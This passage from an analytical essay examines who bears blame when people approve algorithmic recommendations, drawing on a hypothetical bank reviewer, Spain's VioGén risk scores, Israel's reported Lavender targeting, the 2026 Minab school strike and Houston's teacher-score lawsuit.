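Financial consequences can also affect how people assign blame. In a final round, some jurors learned that a deployer with at least 51% of the fault might have to pay all the damages. One juror then raised the deployer's share from 10% to exactly 51%, based on an assumption that was not in the case description. Such changes were rare. Across all the legal rules of this kind that Nguyen and colleagues tested, about 4% of verdicts crossed a threshold that changed who had to pay, compared with 2% among jurors who saw no such threshold.

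The public's judgements still deserve some weight. People blamed whoever chose the crime and made allowances for those who seemed to have less freedom, which is close to how philosophers apply the control condition. Their judgements go wrong most easily when they have to guess the facts. Participants in Nyilasy and colleagues' experiments had no information about what the employee knew or could have changed. If a survey found that most people blamed Ruth for Daniel's refusal, the bank would have good reason to explain publicly that she had no power to override the score, but the survey would not be evidence that she had that power.

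## When approving a machine's recommendation is a human decision

Suppose the bank now lets Ruth override the system. It prints "lend" or "refuse" beside each name, and nothing happens until she clicks "approve" or "reject". The bank can then tell Daniel that a person decided his case. But Ruth can answer for the decision only if she had enough control and knowledge when she made it, and having a button to click does not give her enough of either.

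### What a reviewer needs

Blame requires both knowledge and control. The first two practical conditions below come from the need for knowledge, and the rest come from the need for control.

- Information the system lacks. If Ruth sees only the facts in the file, she can at best repeat the system's calculation. She needs the doctor's letter.
- Time to use it. A letter she has no time to open is no better than a missing one.
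- Authority to refuse. Her rejection has to stand, without a manager routinely reversing it.
- No penalty for refusing. If each rejection means an hour of paperwork or a smaller bonus, she will approve recommendations she doubts.
- A real choice of actions. If "reject" only sends the file back through the same formula, Daniel gets the same answer.

In the punishment experiment by Leib and colleagues, people judged a selfish choice more harshly when it went against good advice. Ruth can expect similarly harsh judgment if she rejects a "refuse" recommendation and the borrower defaults, so approving the recommendation is safer for her even at a bank that never disciplines anyone.

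### The arithmetic of a full inbox

If a system errs in a share *e* of cases and the reviewer catches a share *c* of the errors, the share of decisions that are still wrong afterwards is

*e*(1 − *c*).

This assumes that the reviewer never replaces a correct recommendation with a wrong decision. Many of the bail judges who overrode their algorithm did that, so the true figure may be worse.

The numbers in this example are invented. The bank's system is wrong 10% of the time. Ruth needs 12 minutes to read a file and its letters properly, so she can read 40 files in an eight-hour day. She catches 90% of the errors in the files she reads. If the bank sends her *n* files a day, and *n* is more than 40, she reads 40 and approves the rest unread, so the share of errors she catches is *c* = 0.9 × 40/*n*.

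| Files per day | Errors caught (*c*) | Decisions still wrong | Wrong decisions per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 90% | 1.0% | 0.4 |
| 80 | 45% | 5.5% | 4.4 |
| 400 | 9% | 9.1% | 36.4 |

Ten times the caseload produces 91 times as many wrong decisions. In practice Ruth would probably skim all 400 files, which might catch more of the obvious errors and fewer of the subtle ones. But she can't get back to 90% by trying harder, and the head of lending could have worked this out before he set her caseload.

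### Trusting the output too much

A reviewer with plenty of time may still miss errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Human Rights Watch (2024) attributes this bias partly to a belief that machines are more neutral than people. It cites studies, some on military tools, in which people kept relying on automated outputs that other information contradicted. An essay in War on the Rocks predicts that the problem will grow as AI becomes more capable.

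Reviewers probably check less carefully as a system becomes more accurate, since someone who has checked 99 correct recommendations in a row has little reason to look hard at the next one. This may not make the decisions worse. A system that errs 10% of the time with a reviewer who catches 90% of the errors leaves 1% of decisions wrong, and so does a system that errs 1% of the time with a reviewer who has stopped checking. But in the second case nobody has really reviewed the recommendations, so the reviewer's signature is misleading.

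People don't always defer to machines. Judges in Kentucky went against the recommendation on money bail in about half of cases. They had their own views about defendants, and an officer who has never formed a view is probably easier to sway. Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher who studies AI's influence on decisions, suggests that people state their own decision before they see the machine's.

### What happens when there is only one option

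Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested how having fewer options affects a reviewer's sense of responsibility. They had 274 people watch ten short videos of a delivery drone in flight. Each time the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather, the screen listed six possible actions, and participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending on the group. The right action was available in the first nine flights, but in the last, every action ended in a crash.

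Participants who had only one action available felt less responsible for a crash than those who had two, four or six. They also thought they had known less and done less to cause it. Having two actions instead of six made no significant difference. Participants with only one action did not hold the system's developer more responsible.

The one-action group could in principle still reject the action, but across all the groups, participants rejected every action in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because doing so could not save the drone. Faas and colleagues call this a pseudo-choice.

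The experiment measured how responsible people felt, which may differ from how responsible they were. Nobody could have prevented the last crash, so participants with six actions had no more control over it than those with one. The participants with six actions had also made more mistakes on earlier flights, and may have been thinking of crashes they could have avoided. Still, anyone who designs such screens should worry that adding a second button might be enough to make Ruth feel responsible, whether or not the button does anything useful.

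The single-action group also made the best decisions, because this AI never greyed out the right action. A human reviewer is there for cases where the machine is wrong, but the experiment did not test an AI that greyed out the right action and left a bad one.

### VioGén

Police in most of Spain have used recommendations of this kind since 2007. When a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner, an officer fills in a questionnaire in a program called VioGén, with questions such as whether the man used a weapon or has threatened suicide. The program then assigns a risk level, which determines her protection, from occasional calls to a round-the-clock guard. Officers can raise the level by hand, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*.

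In a New York Times investigation republished by The Star (2024), officials said that police accept Viogén's risk rating about 95% of the time. The figure may be old, because AlgorithmWatch traces the same number to a 2014 study. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* concludes from this figure that police are leaving the decision to an algorithm.

The 95% approval rate can't establish that by itself. If officers never override a correct recommendation, the share of cases they override equals the system's error rate multiplied by the share of errors they catch. They would override 5% of cases if the system erred in 5% and they caught every error, but also if it erred in 30% and they caught one in six.

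What police knew and how much time they had are better evidence. In some places one officer looks after more than 100 victims. In January 2022 Lobna Hemid's husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. VioGén rated her risk as low, the police accepted the rating, and she went home without further protection. Seven weeks later he stabbed her to death. Neighbours had heard her screams during the beating, and staff at her children's school had seen signs of trouble. Those facts might have justified an override, but the neighbours and staff told the Times that the police had not interviewed them.

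A second reviewer doesn't help much if they rely on the same score as the first. In 2016 Stefany González Escarraman went to the police near Seville after her husband punched and choked her, and VioGén rated her risk as negligible. The next day a judge refused her a restraining order, citing the rating and her husband's lack of a criminal record. He killed her about a month later. Two reviewers who each catch half the errors will together catch three quarters if they work independently, but only half if they miss the same errors.

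Spain's Interior Ministry defends the system, saying that repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to about 15% and that killings are too rare to predict accurately. The Times found that 55 of the 98 women killed after an assessment had a negligible or low rating, but so did 83% of active cases. Together, these figures imply that women with the lower ratings were about a quarter as likely to be killed as the others. This estimate is rough because the two figures cover different years and police gave women with higher ratings more protection. Still, the rating does seem to contain information, so officers are right to give it weight, though they would still have to look for what it leaves out.

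The ministry has since changed the program. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that VioGén 2, announced in January 2025, can no longer label a woman as facing no risk and makes police enter more information. A year later, the murder near Málaga of a 33-year-old woman whom police had on record as low risk drew new criticism, according to La Voz de Galicia's *Bajo la lupa el sistema de protección VioGén* (2026).

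Officials then said they would add several warning signs, including attempted strangulation, attacks during pregnancy and threats to kill the children. *El sistema Viogén ampliará sus indicadores de riesgo* (El País, 2026) quotes a description of strangulation as the main indicator of lethal violence after earlier physical violence. An officer who knew in 2016 that Escarraman's husband had choked her therefore had a strong reason to raise her rating. In December 2026 the ministry was still preparing the new protocol, and *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* (Borraz, 2026) reports that the next government will have to introduce it.

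Fernando Miró, who directs the research centre revising the VioGén system, says the ministry's one red line is that an algorithm may not decide alone (quoted in El Español's *VioGén 2.0, el nuevo sistema del Gobierno que 'blinda' a víctimas* (2026)). An officer who accepts every rating within seconds would comply with that rule.

### Lavender

The worst mistake with VioGén is to approve a rating that is too low, while with Lavender, a system the Israeli military has used in Gaza, it is to approve one that is too high. Human Rights Watch describes Lavender as a machine-learning tool that scores people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group, and reports that officers set the score above which a person can become a target. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, suggests that sharing a chat group with a suspected militant or repeatedly changing phones,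 for example, might raise a person's score in a system like this.

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers. According to a passage reproduced by Longreads (2024), early in the war the army let officers adopt the target lists of a machine called Lavender without checking why it had chosen someone or examining the raw intelligence. One source said he usually spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was a man. The officers knew that Lavender was wrong in roughly 10% of cases, according to +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*.

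If these accounts are right, *c* was close to zero. Checking a target's sex catches only women whom Lavender marked by mistake, so a man with no link to Hamas would still pass. The list reportedly held 37,000 people, so an error rate of 10% would mean about 3,700 were wrongly marked, though the army did not necessarily attack all of them.

A heavy caseload may not fully explain why officers checked targets so briefly. One officer, quoted in TRT World's *Israel's AI system 'Lavender' decides who lives and dies in Gaza*, said he handled dozens of targets a day at 20 seconds each. At that speed, sixty targets take 20 minutes. He may have had other duties, but the army also seems to have asked for very little checking.

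The military denied the reports in *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (The Guardian, 2024). It said that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict who is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. The claim about prediction is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 talk in which Unit 8200's head of AI described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes that this tool was Lavender or something built on the same technology. The claim about independent examination could still be true.

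Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, suggests that the military was describing its rules while the officers were describing what they did, and observes that the military never explicitly denied the 20 seconds. He also cites the pace of the bombing. Israel struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour, and he estimates that about ten military lawyers were on duty for targeting at any time. But those figures give each lawyer nearly 17 minutes per target, and the army had probably checked some of the targets before the war. A former military lawyer also replied to Elliott that not every target needs a lawyer's review. The pace suggests haste, but the only evidence for the 20 seconds is still the officers' accounts.

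*NAZA*, a documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor released in September 2026, added testimony from 24 anonymous interviewees. One of them put Lavender's error rate at 15%, according to The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave*. The same article criticises the film for offering no independent verification and for making it hard to tell who had first-hand knowledge of what. The military rejected the film's allegations, said nobody could verify the speakers' identities, and repeated that only humans select and approve strikes (The Times of Israel's *IDF rejects testimonies in Israeli-made documentary about AI-powered killing in Gaza*). The interviewees spoke about many different subjects, so the film adds less evidence on Lavender than 24 accounts of the system would.

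Defenders of the army rightly point out that the original report also described a separate assessment of expected civilian harm before a strike, as The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* notes. That assessment can save bystanders, but it can't correct a mistaken identification because it estimates the harm to everyone except the target.

The legal scholar Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak published a paper on Lavender in June 2026. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (Woodcock and Rehak, 2026), Rehak says that when aircraft were ready and the day's targets had run out, the military lowered the threshold score to produce more. Their work relies largely on journalists' anonymous sources, so it doesn't independently confirm what those journalists reported. If the claim is true, each reduction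 added people who were more likely to be civilians, which raised *e*, and made the list longer, which left less time for each name and lowered *c*.

### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Elish calls an operator a "moral crumple zone" when they take the blame for a failure and so protect the technology and the organisation behind it, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Agudo describes the same pattern in Spain, where the system gets the credit for a success, but a human gets the blame for a failure because they didn't monitor the system properly.

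Ruth would be in this position if the bank gave her 400 files a day and then dismissed her for approving a bad refusal. The head of lending set the caseload, hired the staff and decided how much rejecting a recommendation would count against her. He could have worked out that about 36 decisions a day would be wrong. He also told customers that a person was checking, which makes his conduct worse than that of a manager who used the same system with no reviewer and admitted it.

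In Spain, governments decide how many officers there are for each victim. In 2020, Escarraman's family won a judgment against the state, rather than an individual officer, for failing to measure her risk adequately. In Gaza, if the 2024 accounts are accurate, the commanders who approved the lists and demanded so little checking are most responsible for the cursory reviews.

The reviewer may still be to blame. An officer who knows that one in ten names is wrong, and that he can't tell which from his own check, has the relevant knowledge. He may not be able to change the procedure, but he can ask for the raw intelligence, take longer over each name or refuse to sign. The threat of a reprimand might excuse Ruth for approving a loan refusal she doubted, but it is a much weaker excuse for approving a killing. Whatever blame the officer deserves doesn't reduce his commanders' share.

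### The approval button

Armed forces have a serious argument for human approval. The IDF (2024, updated October 2026) says its rules require an analyst to identify each target, an authorised intelligence officer to approve it, and an operational commander to decide whether to strike. No tool may be the sole basis for a target. The military argues that software that gathers the relevant sources makes analysts better informed and less likely to make mistakes. An analyst who worked this way would have information beyond the machine's suggestion, and the commander could refuse to strike. But the account includes no minimum review time and no figure for how often analysts reject a suggestion.

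The War on the Rocks essay gives another reason to keep people involved. A strike can be lawful and still be a mistake, for example if it would kill a commander who is secretly discussing a ceasefire, and no formula settles whether to go ahead. The essay warns that a thousand strikes in 24 hours, a pace widely reported in the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, leaves about 86 seconds for each decision. That figure assumes one team makes every decision in turn, whereas fifty teams working in parallel would have 72 minutes for each. The number of trained reviewers for each recommendation is therefore what matters, and governments can choose to pay for more of them. The essay proposes redesigning oversight, partly by using AI to challenge the recommendations before a commander sees them.

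American policy leaves open how much checking is required. Military Times reports that the Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapon systems requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The phrase does not specify how much time or information is enough. A flexible standard makes some sense, because a ship's defences have seconds to react to an incoming missile, while planners may study a building for weeks. The directive governs weapons, so a program that only recommends targets may fall outside it.

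In September 2026, some months after the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, witnesses raised this point before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US Congress. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," said Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance. She said the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, wanted policymakers to ask whether anyone could audit a system's decisions afterwards. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment called for the Pentagon to collect data on whether AI-assisted strikes had hit their intended targets.

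The commission had opened the hearing with a story from Kirkuk, Iraq, in 2004. An American squad leader, Nick Ellison, came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. Ellison had the authority to act on information that no database contained, and an officer who sees only a name and a score does not get that chance.

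Armies and banks could measure a reviewer's control instead of assuming it. They could add recommendations they know to be wrong to the queue and count how many the reviewers reject, which gives an estimate of *c*. If the estimate were near zero, calling the approval a check would be dishonest.

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, concentrating on weapons that act without human approval. In 2023 they instructed a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to a review conference in 2026. They left open whether the agreement would be a binding treaty. The group works by consensus, so a single country can block a text. Even a strict ban on weapons that select and attack targets by themselves might not affect a system like Lavender, because a human approves each name.

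## The strike on the Minab school

People also approved the target on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, when American missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The school stood on land that had once been part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and the American military's main intelligence database still listed it as a Guard facility. An American analyst had noticed changes at the site seven years earlier and recorded them in a different computer system, but the database entry stayed the same.

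### The attack and the dead

The missiles struck between 10.30 and 11.30 in the morning, during the school week. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026), an activist site's summary of a United Nations report, describes two hits on the school a short time apart. The first struck the lower floor and the second the upper floor, where children had moved.

Weapons specialists identified the missile as a Tomahawk. Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, points out that only the United States fired Tomahawks in that war. The Trump administration nevertheless blamed Iran at first, without offering evidence, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). In May Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command (Centcom), which conducted the attack, conceded that the Pentagon's inquiry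 had "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

The death toll was still not final in September, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. Amnesty International (2026) recorded the Iranian authorities' first figures, and Shalev gives two other counts. ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026), relaying a New York Times story, gives a higher total.

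| Who counted | Dead | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian authorities, early March | 168 | at least 110 |
| ARY News, 12 March | 182 | 168 |
| Minab's prosecutor, April | 156 | 120 |
| Independent investigators | 157 | 123 |

The early Iranian figures don't add up. The judiciary's news agency announced at least 110 dead schoolchildren but divided them into 66 boys and 54 girls, which makes 120. With the 26 teachers and four parents it also listed, the total is 150, not 168. ARY News probably mistook the total number of dead for the number of students and then added 14 teachers. The best estimate is about 156 dead, including some 120 children, since the later counts differ by one death and three children.

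### How the school stayed on the list

A barrier and a separate entrance divided the school from the base in 2016, according to ARY News. A satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

The fullest account of what happened next comes from Bloomberg reporting that appeared in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. It relies on officials with direct involvement in the Pentagon's internal inquiry, who would not give their names. Together with the New York Times story, it suggests this sequence:

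1. Years before the war, American intelligence identified the whole site as a military compound.
2. By 2019 an analyst had detected changes and logged remarks about them in a system with no connection to the main military intelligence database. The old classification remained.
3. In late February 2026 the administration demanded an overwhelming assault, and planners looked for strikes that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. The Guard's navy was high on Centcom's list.
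4. Planners fed the site, with its old classification, into the Maven Smart System. This is software from the company Palantir that combines more than 150 kinds of data and helps officers plan strikes. The site emerged as one of the recommended targets for the first day.
5. Centcom set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.
6. The target went through a review that traditionally involves intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. Preparing lists of proposed targets had once taken staff hours, but Maven condensed much of that work into several minutes.
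7. Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams looked at the site. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of these teams, and Centcom's had gone from ten people to one.
8. American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, the school among them.

The reviewers in the sixth step may have shared a source, as the Spanish police and judge did when they relied on the same VioGén rating. That would make the review less thorough than it sounds. If each of the six groups caught half of all wrongly listed sites, 1 in 64 of those sites would get past all six when the groups worked independently, but half would get through when they all missed the same errors.

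Haste can explain why nobody caught this mistake in the last few days before the strike, but the entry had been wrong for about nine years by then. At an hour per site, 25 people could check 1,000 sites against recent satellite images in one working week. The military keeps many more sites on file than it attacks on any one day, but it also had years to check them.

### A fact in the wrong system

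The analyst's note, like Daniel's illness, is an omitted variable. The bank may have had no place to record that Daniel had been in hospital, but the American government had recorded the changes at Minab in a system that did not feed the database its targeting staff used. A reviewer could have considered the note only if they knew that it existed and where to find it.

Its relevance was also much clearer than that of a doctor's letter. Finding a school at a site listed as a naval facility is as clear a reason to make an exception as Meehl's broken leg. Military experts told the news site Semafor that a target identified as a school would have come off the list.

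The defence of scores that leave information out doesn't apply here. Nobody has suggested a reason for keeping the note out of the database, and probably nobody decided that it shouldn't count. Credit scores, by contrast, exclude race for a reason, and Ofqual could explain why it ignored teachers' grades.

Testing the software would not have revealed the problem either. The head of lending could have discovered that his formula ignored illness by testing it on an invented applicant. But an engineer who tested Maven on accurate entries might have found that it handled all of them correctly, because the error was in the record. Someone had to compare the record with the place to find the error.

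How much the note would have helped depends on what it said, which is not public. The Los Angeles Times describes it only as remarks about modifications to the site. If the analyst wrote "school", anyone who read the note would have known to take the building off the target list. If the analyst wrote only that a new wall had gone up, a reader would have had to look at a recent image to see why the wall mattered.

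### Whether to blame the AI

Suspicion fell on AI within days. Fortune (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that the military had used Anthropic's model Claude in its attack on Iran. It also interviewed Craig Jones, a researcher on military lawyers, who had told the Guardian that the "AI machine" recommended targets faster in some ways than "the speed of thought". Air Force Times described Claude as part of Maven, where it ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes. These reports concerned the campaign in general, and none established that Claude had ranked the school or that any model had chosen it.

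In mid-March, Albergotti (2026) reported the opposite view in the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, citing former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. They said the compound would have been a "deliberate" target, meaning one that people select in advance, from a list the military had compiled over decades. AI was then mostly helping to identify unknown or moving targets. Analysts had missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database, even though a scan of Iranian business listings turned it up. Albergotti thought an AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because it can take in far more information than people can.

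The officials from the Pentagon inquiry later described a larger role for AI, saying that some Centcom personnel had relied too much on the AI in Maven and had expected it to flag stale information or inconsistencies. It is unclear where this expectation came from. The officials listed the over-reliance alongside outdated intelligence, hurried planning and the cuts in civilian protection.

These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. Albergotti's sources explain how the site got onto the list, and the officials explain why nobody took it off. People made the original error without AI. Trust in Maven may then have removed a chance to correct it, though more careful reviewers might also have missed it.

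This resembles automation bias, except that the staff seem to have trusted Maven to perform a check it did not perform. Ruth made the same mistake when she thought the comments box fed into Daniel's score. Centcom staff may have taken the absence of a warning as confirmation that the intelligence was current.

Palantir denies that its software was at fault. A spokesperson said the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for data quality. They added that users' understanding of tools like Maven often comes to differ from what the contract provides. After the strike, Palantir built a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work said it had already caught some. That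 account supports Albergotti's claim that software could have prevented the strike, and suggests that Minab was not the only faulty entry.

Others, when asked about AI, have pointed to the human who made the decision. A former CIA director said he believed "it was a human that decided, and it was helped by AI with targeting", according to NDTV's *"Will Find You": Iran Threatens 2 US Officers Who "Ordered" Minab Attack* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the deaths a terrible mistake and said he did not know exactly how the military had used Claude. CounterPunch's *The Machine and the Schoolhouse* (2026), an opinion piece, quotes him as adding that the case "doesn't even violate our red lines", and says this is because a human made the final decision.

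Both men are probably right that a person decided. But whoever approved the target may have had only a few minutes and a record that listed a school as a naval facility, far less than a reviewer needs. CounterPunch objects that software also influences what commanders see before they decide. That is a fair point about targeting systems in general, but at Minab the misleading information came from a database entry that people had written.

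### What each of them controlled and knew

The 2019 analyst noticed the changes and wrote them down, which nobody else seems to have done. The analyst may have had no power to correct the main database, and if so deserves little blame, unless they knew that nobody who chose targets would read the note.

The people who maintained the database had the most time to act. They could have connected it to the system that held the note, or required someone to recheck each entry every few years. They could have learned about the school without secret sources, because it operated openly and satellite images of it were for sale. So their ignorance looks like their own fault. They might have an excuse if their superiors gave them far more entries than they could check, but no figures on their workload are public.

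Centcom's staff had to work at the speed that Maven and their orders allowed. Albergotti reports that reviewers would normally look over targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike and could send anything odd for a computer comparison of old and new images. It is unclear whether anyone requested a comparison, and reviewers who saw only the old information had little reason to. How far their trust in Maven excuses them depends on why they trusted it. If a trainer told them that Maven checked for stale intelligence, they were badly misled. If they merely assumed that it did, they could have asked the former senior officers whom Palantir had at Centcom's headquarters to keep the software running.

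Their commanders could decide how much checking a target received. According to the officials from the inquiry, the civilian-harm team played no part because it had too few people and because someone had decided not to involve it in planning and operations. The published accounts don't name that person.

Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) relays a more serious allegation from CNN that senior commanders bypassed database warnings about outdated intelligence on targets in Iran. Press TV belongs to the Iranian state and has an interest in the story, and its summary leaves open whether such a warning appeared beside the Minab entry. If one did, whoever bypassed it can't claim not to have known about the problem. The omitted variable would also explain much less, because a commander who knows that a record is out of date has a reason to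 check it even without the analyst's note.

The Iranian embassy in South Africa has blamed two officers of an American warship. It published their names, called them criminals and wrote in November, "We will find you." No public evidence suggests that they knew what was at the coordinates or could have checked. If they launched the missiles, they were the last to act and among those with the least control over the choice of target. Their position would then resemble that of an operator in Elish's moral crumple zone, except that an enemy government is assigning the blame.

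Political leaders set the pace of the war and the size of the civilian-harm teams. The Biden administration had expanded civilian protection after an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in 2021. The Pentagon under Hegseth then cut staff across several teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people. Hegseth and other officials have stressed that the United States would not deliberately target civilians, but that does not answer an accusation of carelessness.

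Hegseth's defenders can say that the reviews were never mandatory, and that it remains unclear whether one would have raised doubts about the school. This weakens the claim that the cuts caused these deaths, but it does less to excuse the cuts. A landlord who removes the smoke alarms before a fire has done wrong even if nobody can prove that an alarm would have woken the tenants. Hegseth probably knew nothing about Minab in particular, but anyone could foresee that fewer checks on more than 1,000 targets would make mistaken killings of civilians more likely, and that is enough to make him morally responsible under the looser standard of foresight.

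Palantir controlled how Maven worked, while the government controlled its inputs. The new checking function shows that such a check was technically possible, but it does not show that leaving it out earlier was negligent, since the Pentagon may never have asked for it. More importantly, Palantir shares the blame if its staff at Centcom said nothing despite knowing that officers believed in a safeguard that did not exist. If neither side asked what the other was checking, having only part of the information does not excuse either of them, just as it did not excuse the bank and its engineers.

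Anthropic was further removed from the strike, and no evidence has emerged that Claude affected the decision about the school. Amodei's statement suggests that he did not know how the military used the model. Whether the company could have found out depends on its agreements with Palantir and the Pentagon.

### The United Nations finding

In September 2026 a UN Human Rights Council fact-finding mission investigating abuses in Iran reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack when it struck the school. According to YAC News, the mission concluded that the school building "was the intended point of impact", which rules out a missile aimed at the base that missed. On both the mission's account and the Pentagon officials', the missiles went where the planners had sent them, but the planners had the wrong description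 of the building.

The mission went further than the officials from the inquiry, who described an accumulation of smaller decisions. According to The Business Times' *UN mission cites possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, it held that failing to update the databases and to confirm that the building was a military objective was more than negligence. In its view, the United States knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly.

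The mission's chair, Sara Hossain, told the Council that it had interviewed 73 witnesses and examined satellite images and video, but had no access to Iran (UN Geneva, *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran*, 2026). The interviews also covered Iran's violent suppression of protests, so only some can have concerned Minab. According to Shalev, the mission wrote to Washington three times and got no reply. It was therefore well placed to establish that the building was plainly a school, but much less able to establish what anyone at Centcom was thinking.

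Its finding is also about a country as a whole. The analyst may have known about the changes while the officer who approved the target did not. The United States would then have had the information in its files, even if no individual was reckless. The same difficulty arose with the company that ran the *Herald of Free Enterprise*. Blaming a particular officer would require evidence that this officer knew of the risk or should have known.

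The White House replied that the Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights", and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility because of the Council's bias. Neither reply addressed the evidence about the building. The Pentagon declined to comment.

The mission also called for the United States to compensate the victims in full, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). A government could pay compensation without first deciding which of its officials deserves blame.

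### Which view fits

The view that the deployer is responsible fits Minab best. Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap requires a machine whose behaviour nobody could predict, but the central failure at Minab was an old record that nobody corrected. Responsibility can be traced back from the people who had minutes to check the target to those who had years to do so, and to those who chose the pace and cut the staff. So many people were involved that it is hard to divide the blame, but that is a reason to investigate, since most of them could have acted differently.

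It is less clear that officials used the software to avoid blame. A column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) argued in March that the Pentagon and the White House would surely prefer the public to blame a computer program. But Trump blamed Iran, and in July he told Fox News that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened. The officials who criticised the reliance on AI were anonymous, and in the same interviews they also criticised their own leaders' decisions. So far the government has mostly withheld its account of the strike instead of shifting responsibility to Maven.

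Nothing suggests that Maven itself could be to blame. On the public evidence, it sorted and recommended targets using data people gave it, and it could not understand whether the strike was wrong, just as the bank's formula cannot understand whether refusing Daniel was wrong.

Dividing the blame among individuals would require facts that the government hasn't released, including who approved the target, how long that person looked at it, what the screen displayed and who left out the civilian-harm team. If the records showed a warning next to the Minab entry, for example, much of the blame would move from the people who maintained the database to the commanders who ignored the warning.

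### The unpublished report

The Pentagon's inquiry could answer most of these questions. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that the inquiry began in March and included interviews with service members involved in the strike. It also cites a CNN report that the military delayed a related review of the intelligence. By September, officials said the main report had been nearly complete for several months.

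In October, advisers to Hegseth told Pentagon staff that they intended to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. More than 70 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Hegseth with questions about civilian casualties in Iran. Mark Esper, a defense secretary in Trump's first term, said the country should acknowledge its mistakes and fix them. In late November, after the elections, there was no sign that the Pentagon had released anything.

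Both houses of Congress have drafted language for the annual defence bill that would force the report's release. The House version would give the Pentagon 30 days after completing the report to send it to the Armed Services Committee. In October the Pentagon still described the investigation as ongoing, and the 30 days would not begin as long as it does so.

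## What courts, inquiries and lawmakers do when the computer is blamed

The Pentagon has so far not published its findings on Minab. A school district, a welfare agency or an airline has less freedom to withhold such findings, because the people it harms can sue, and a judge can order it to hand over documents and give reasons. Courts have seldom accepted "the computer did it" as a defense, but they have been much less consistent about what remedy to give the people who sued.

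### Houston's secret teacher scores

From 2011 to 2015, Houston's school district rated many of its teachers with software from the company SAS. The software compared the progress of each teacher's students on standardised tests with the statewide average. It divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty, and used the result to sort teachers into five bands. With a standard error of 2, a teacher whose students fell 4.02 points short of average progress would score −2.01 and be placed in the lowest band, while a shortfall of 3.98 points would give −1.99 and place the teacher one band higher. The district wanted to retain no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

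According to the National Education Policy Center, teachers complained that the scores ignored influences on students that no teacher controls, such as parents. But the lawsuit that nine of them and their union brought in 2014 was mostly about secrecy. Education Week (2017) reported that SAS's formula was proprietary, so neither the teachers nor the district could see how it produced a score. The district also didn't audit the results. It told teachers it couldn't correct one score by itself, because it would have to pay to rerun the analysis for everyone, and other teachers' scores might change.

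In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court in Texas let the teachers go forward with their main claim, that the district had denied them due process. Due process is the constitutional right to a fair procedure before the government takes away something like a job. The judge compared the teachers, who couldn't recalculate their scores, to two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests and couldn't have their urine retested because the samples no longer existed.

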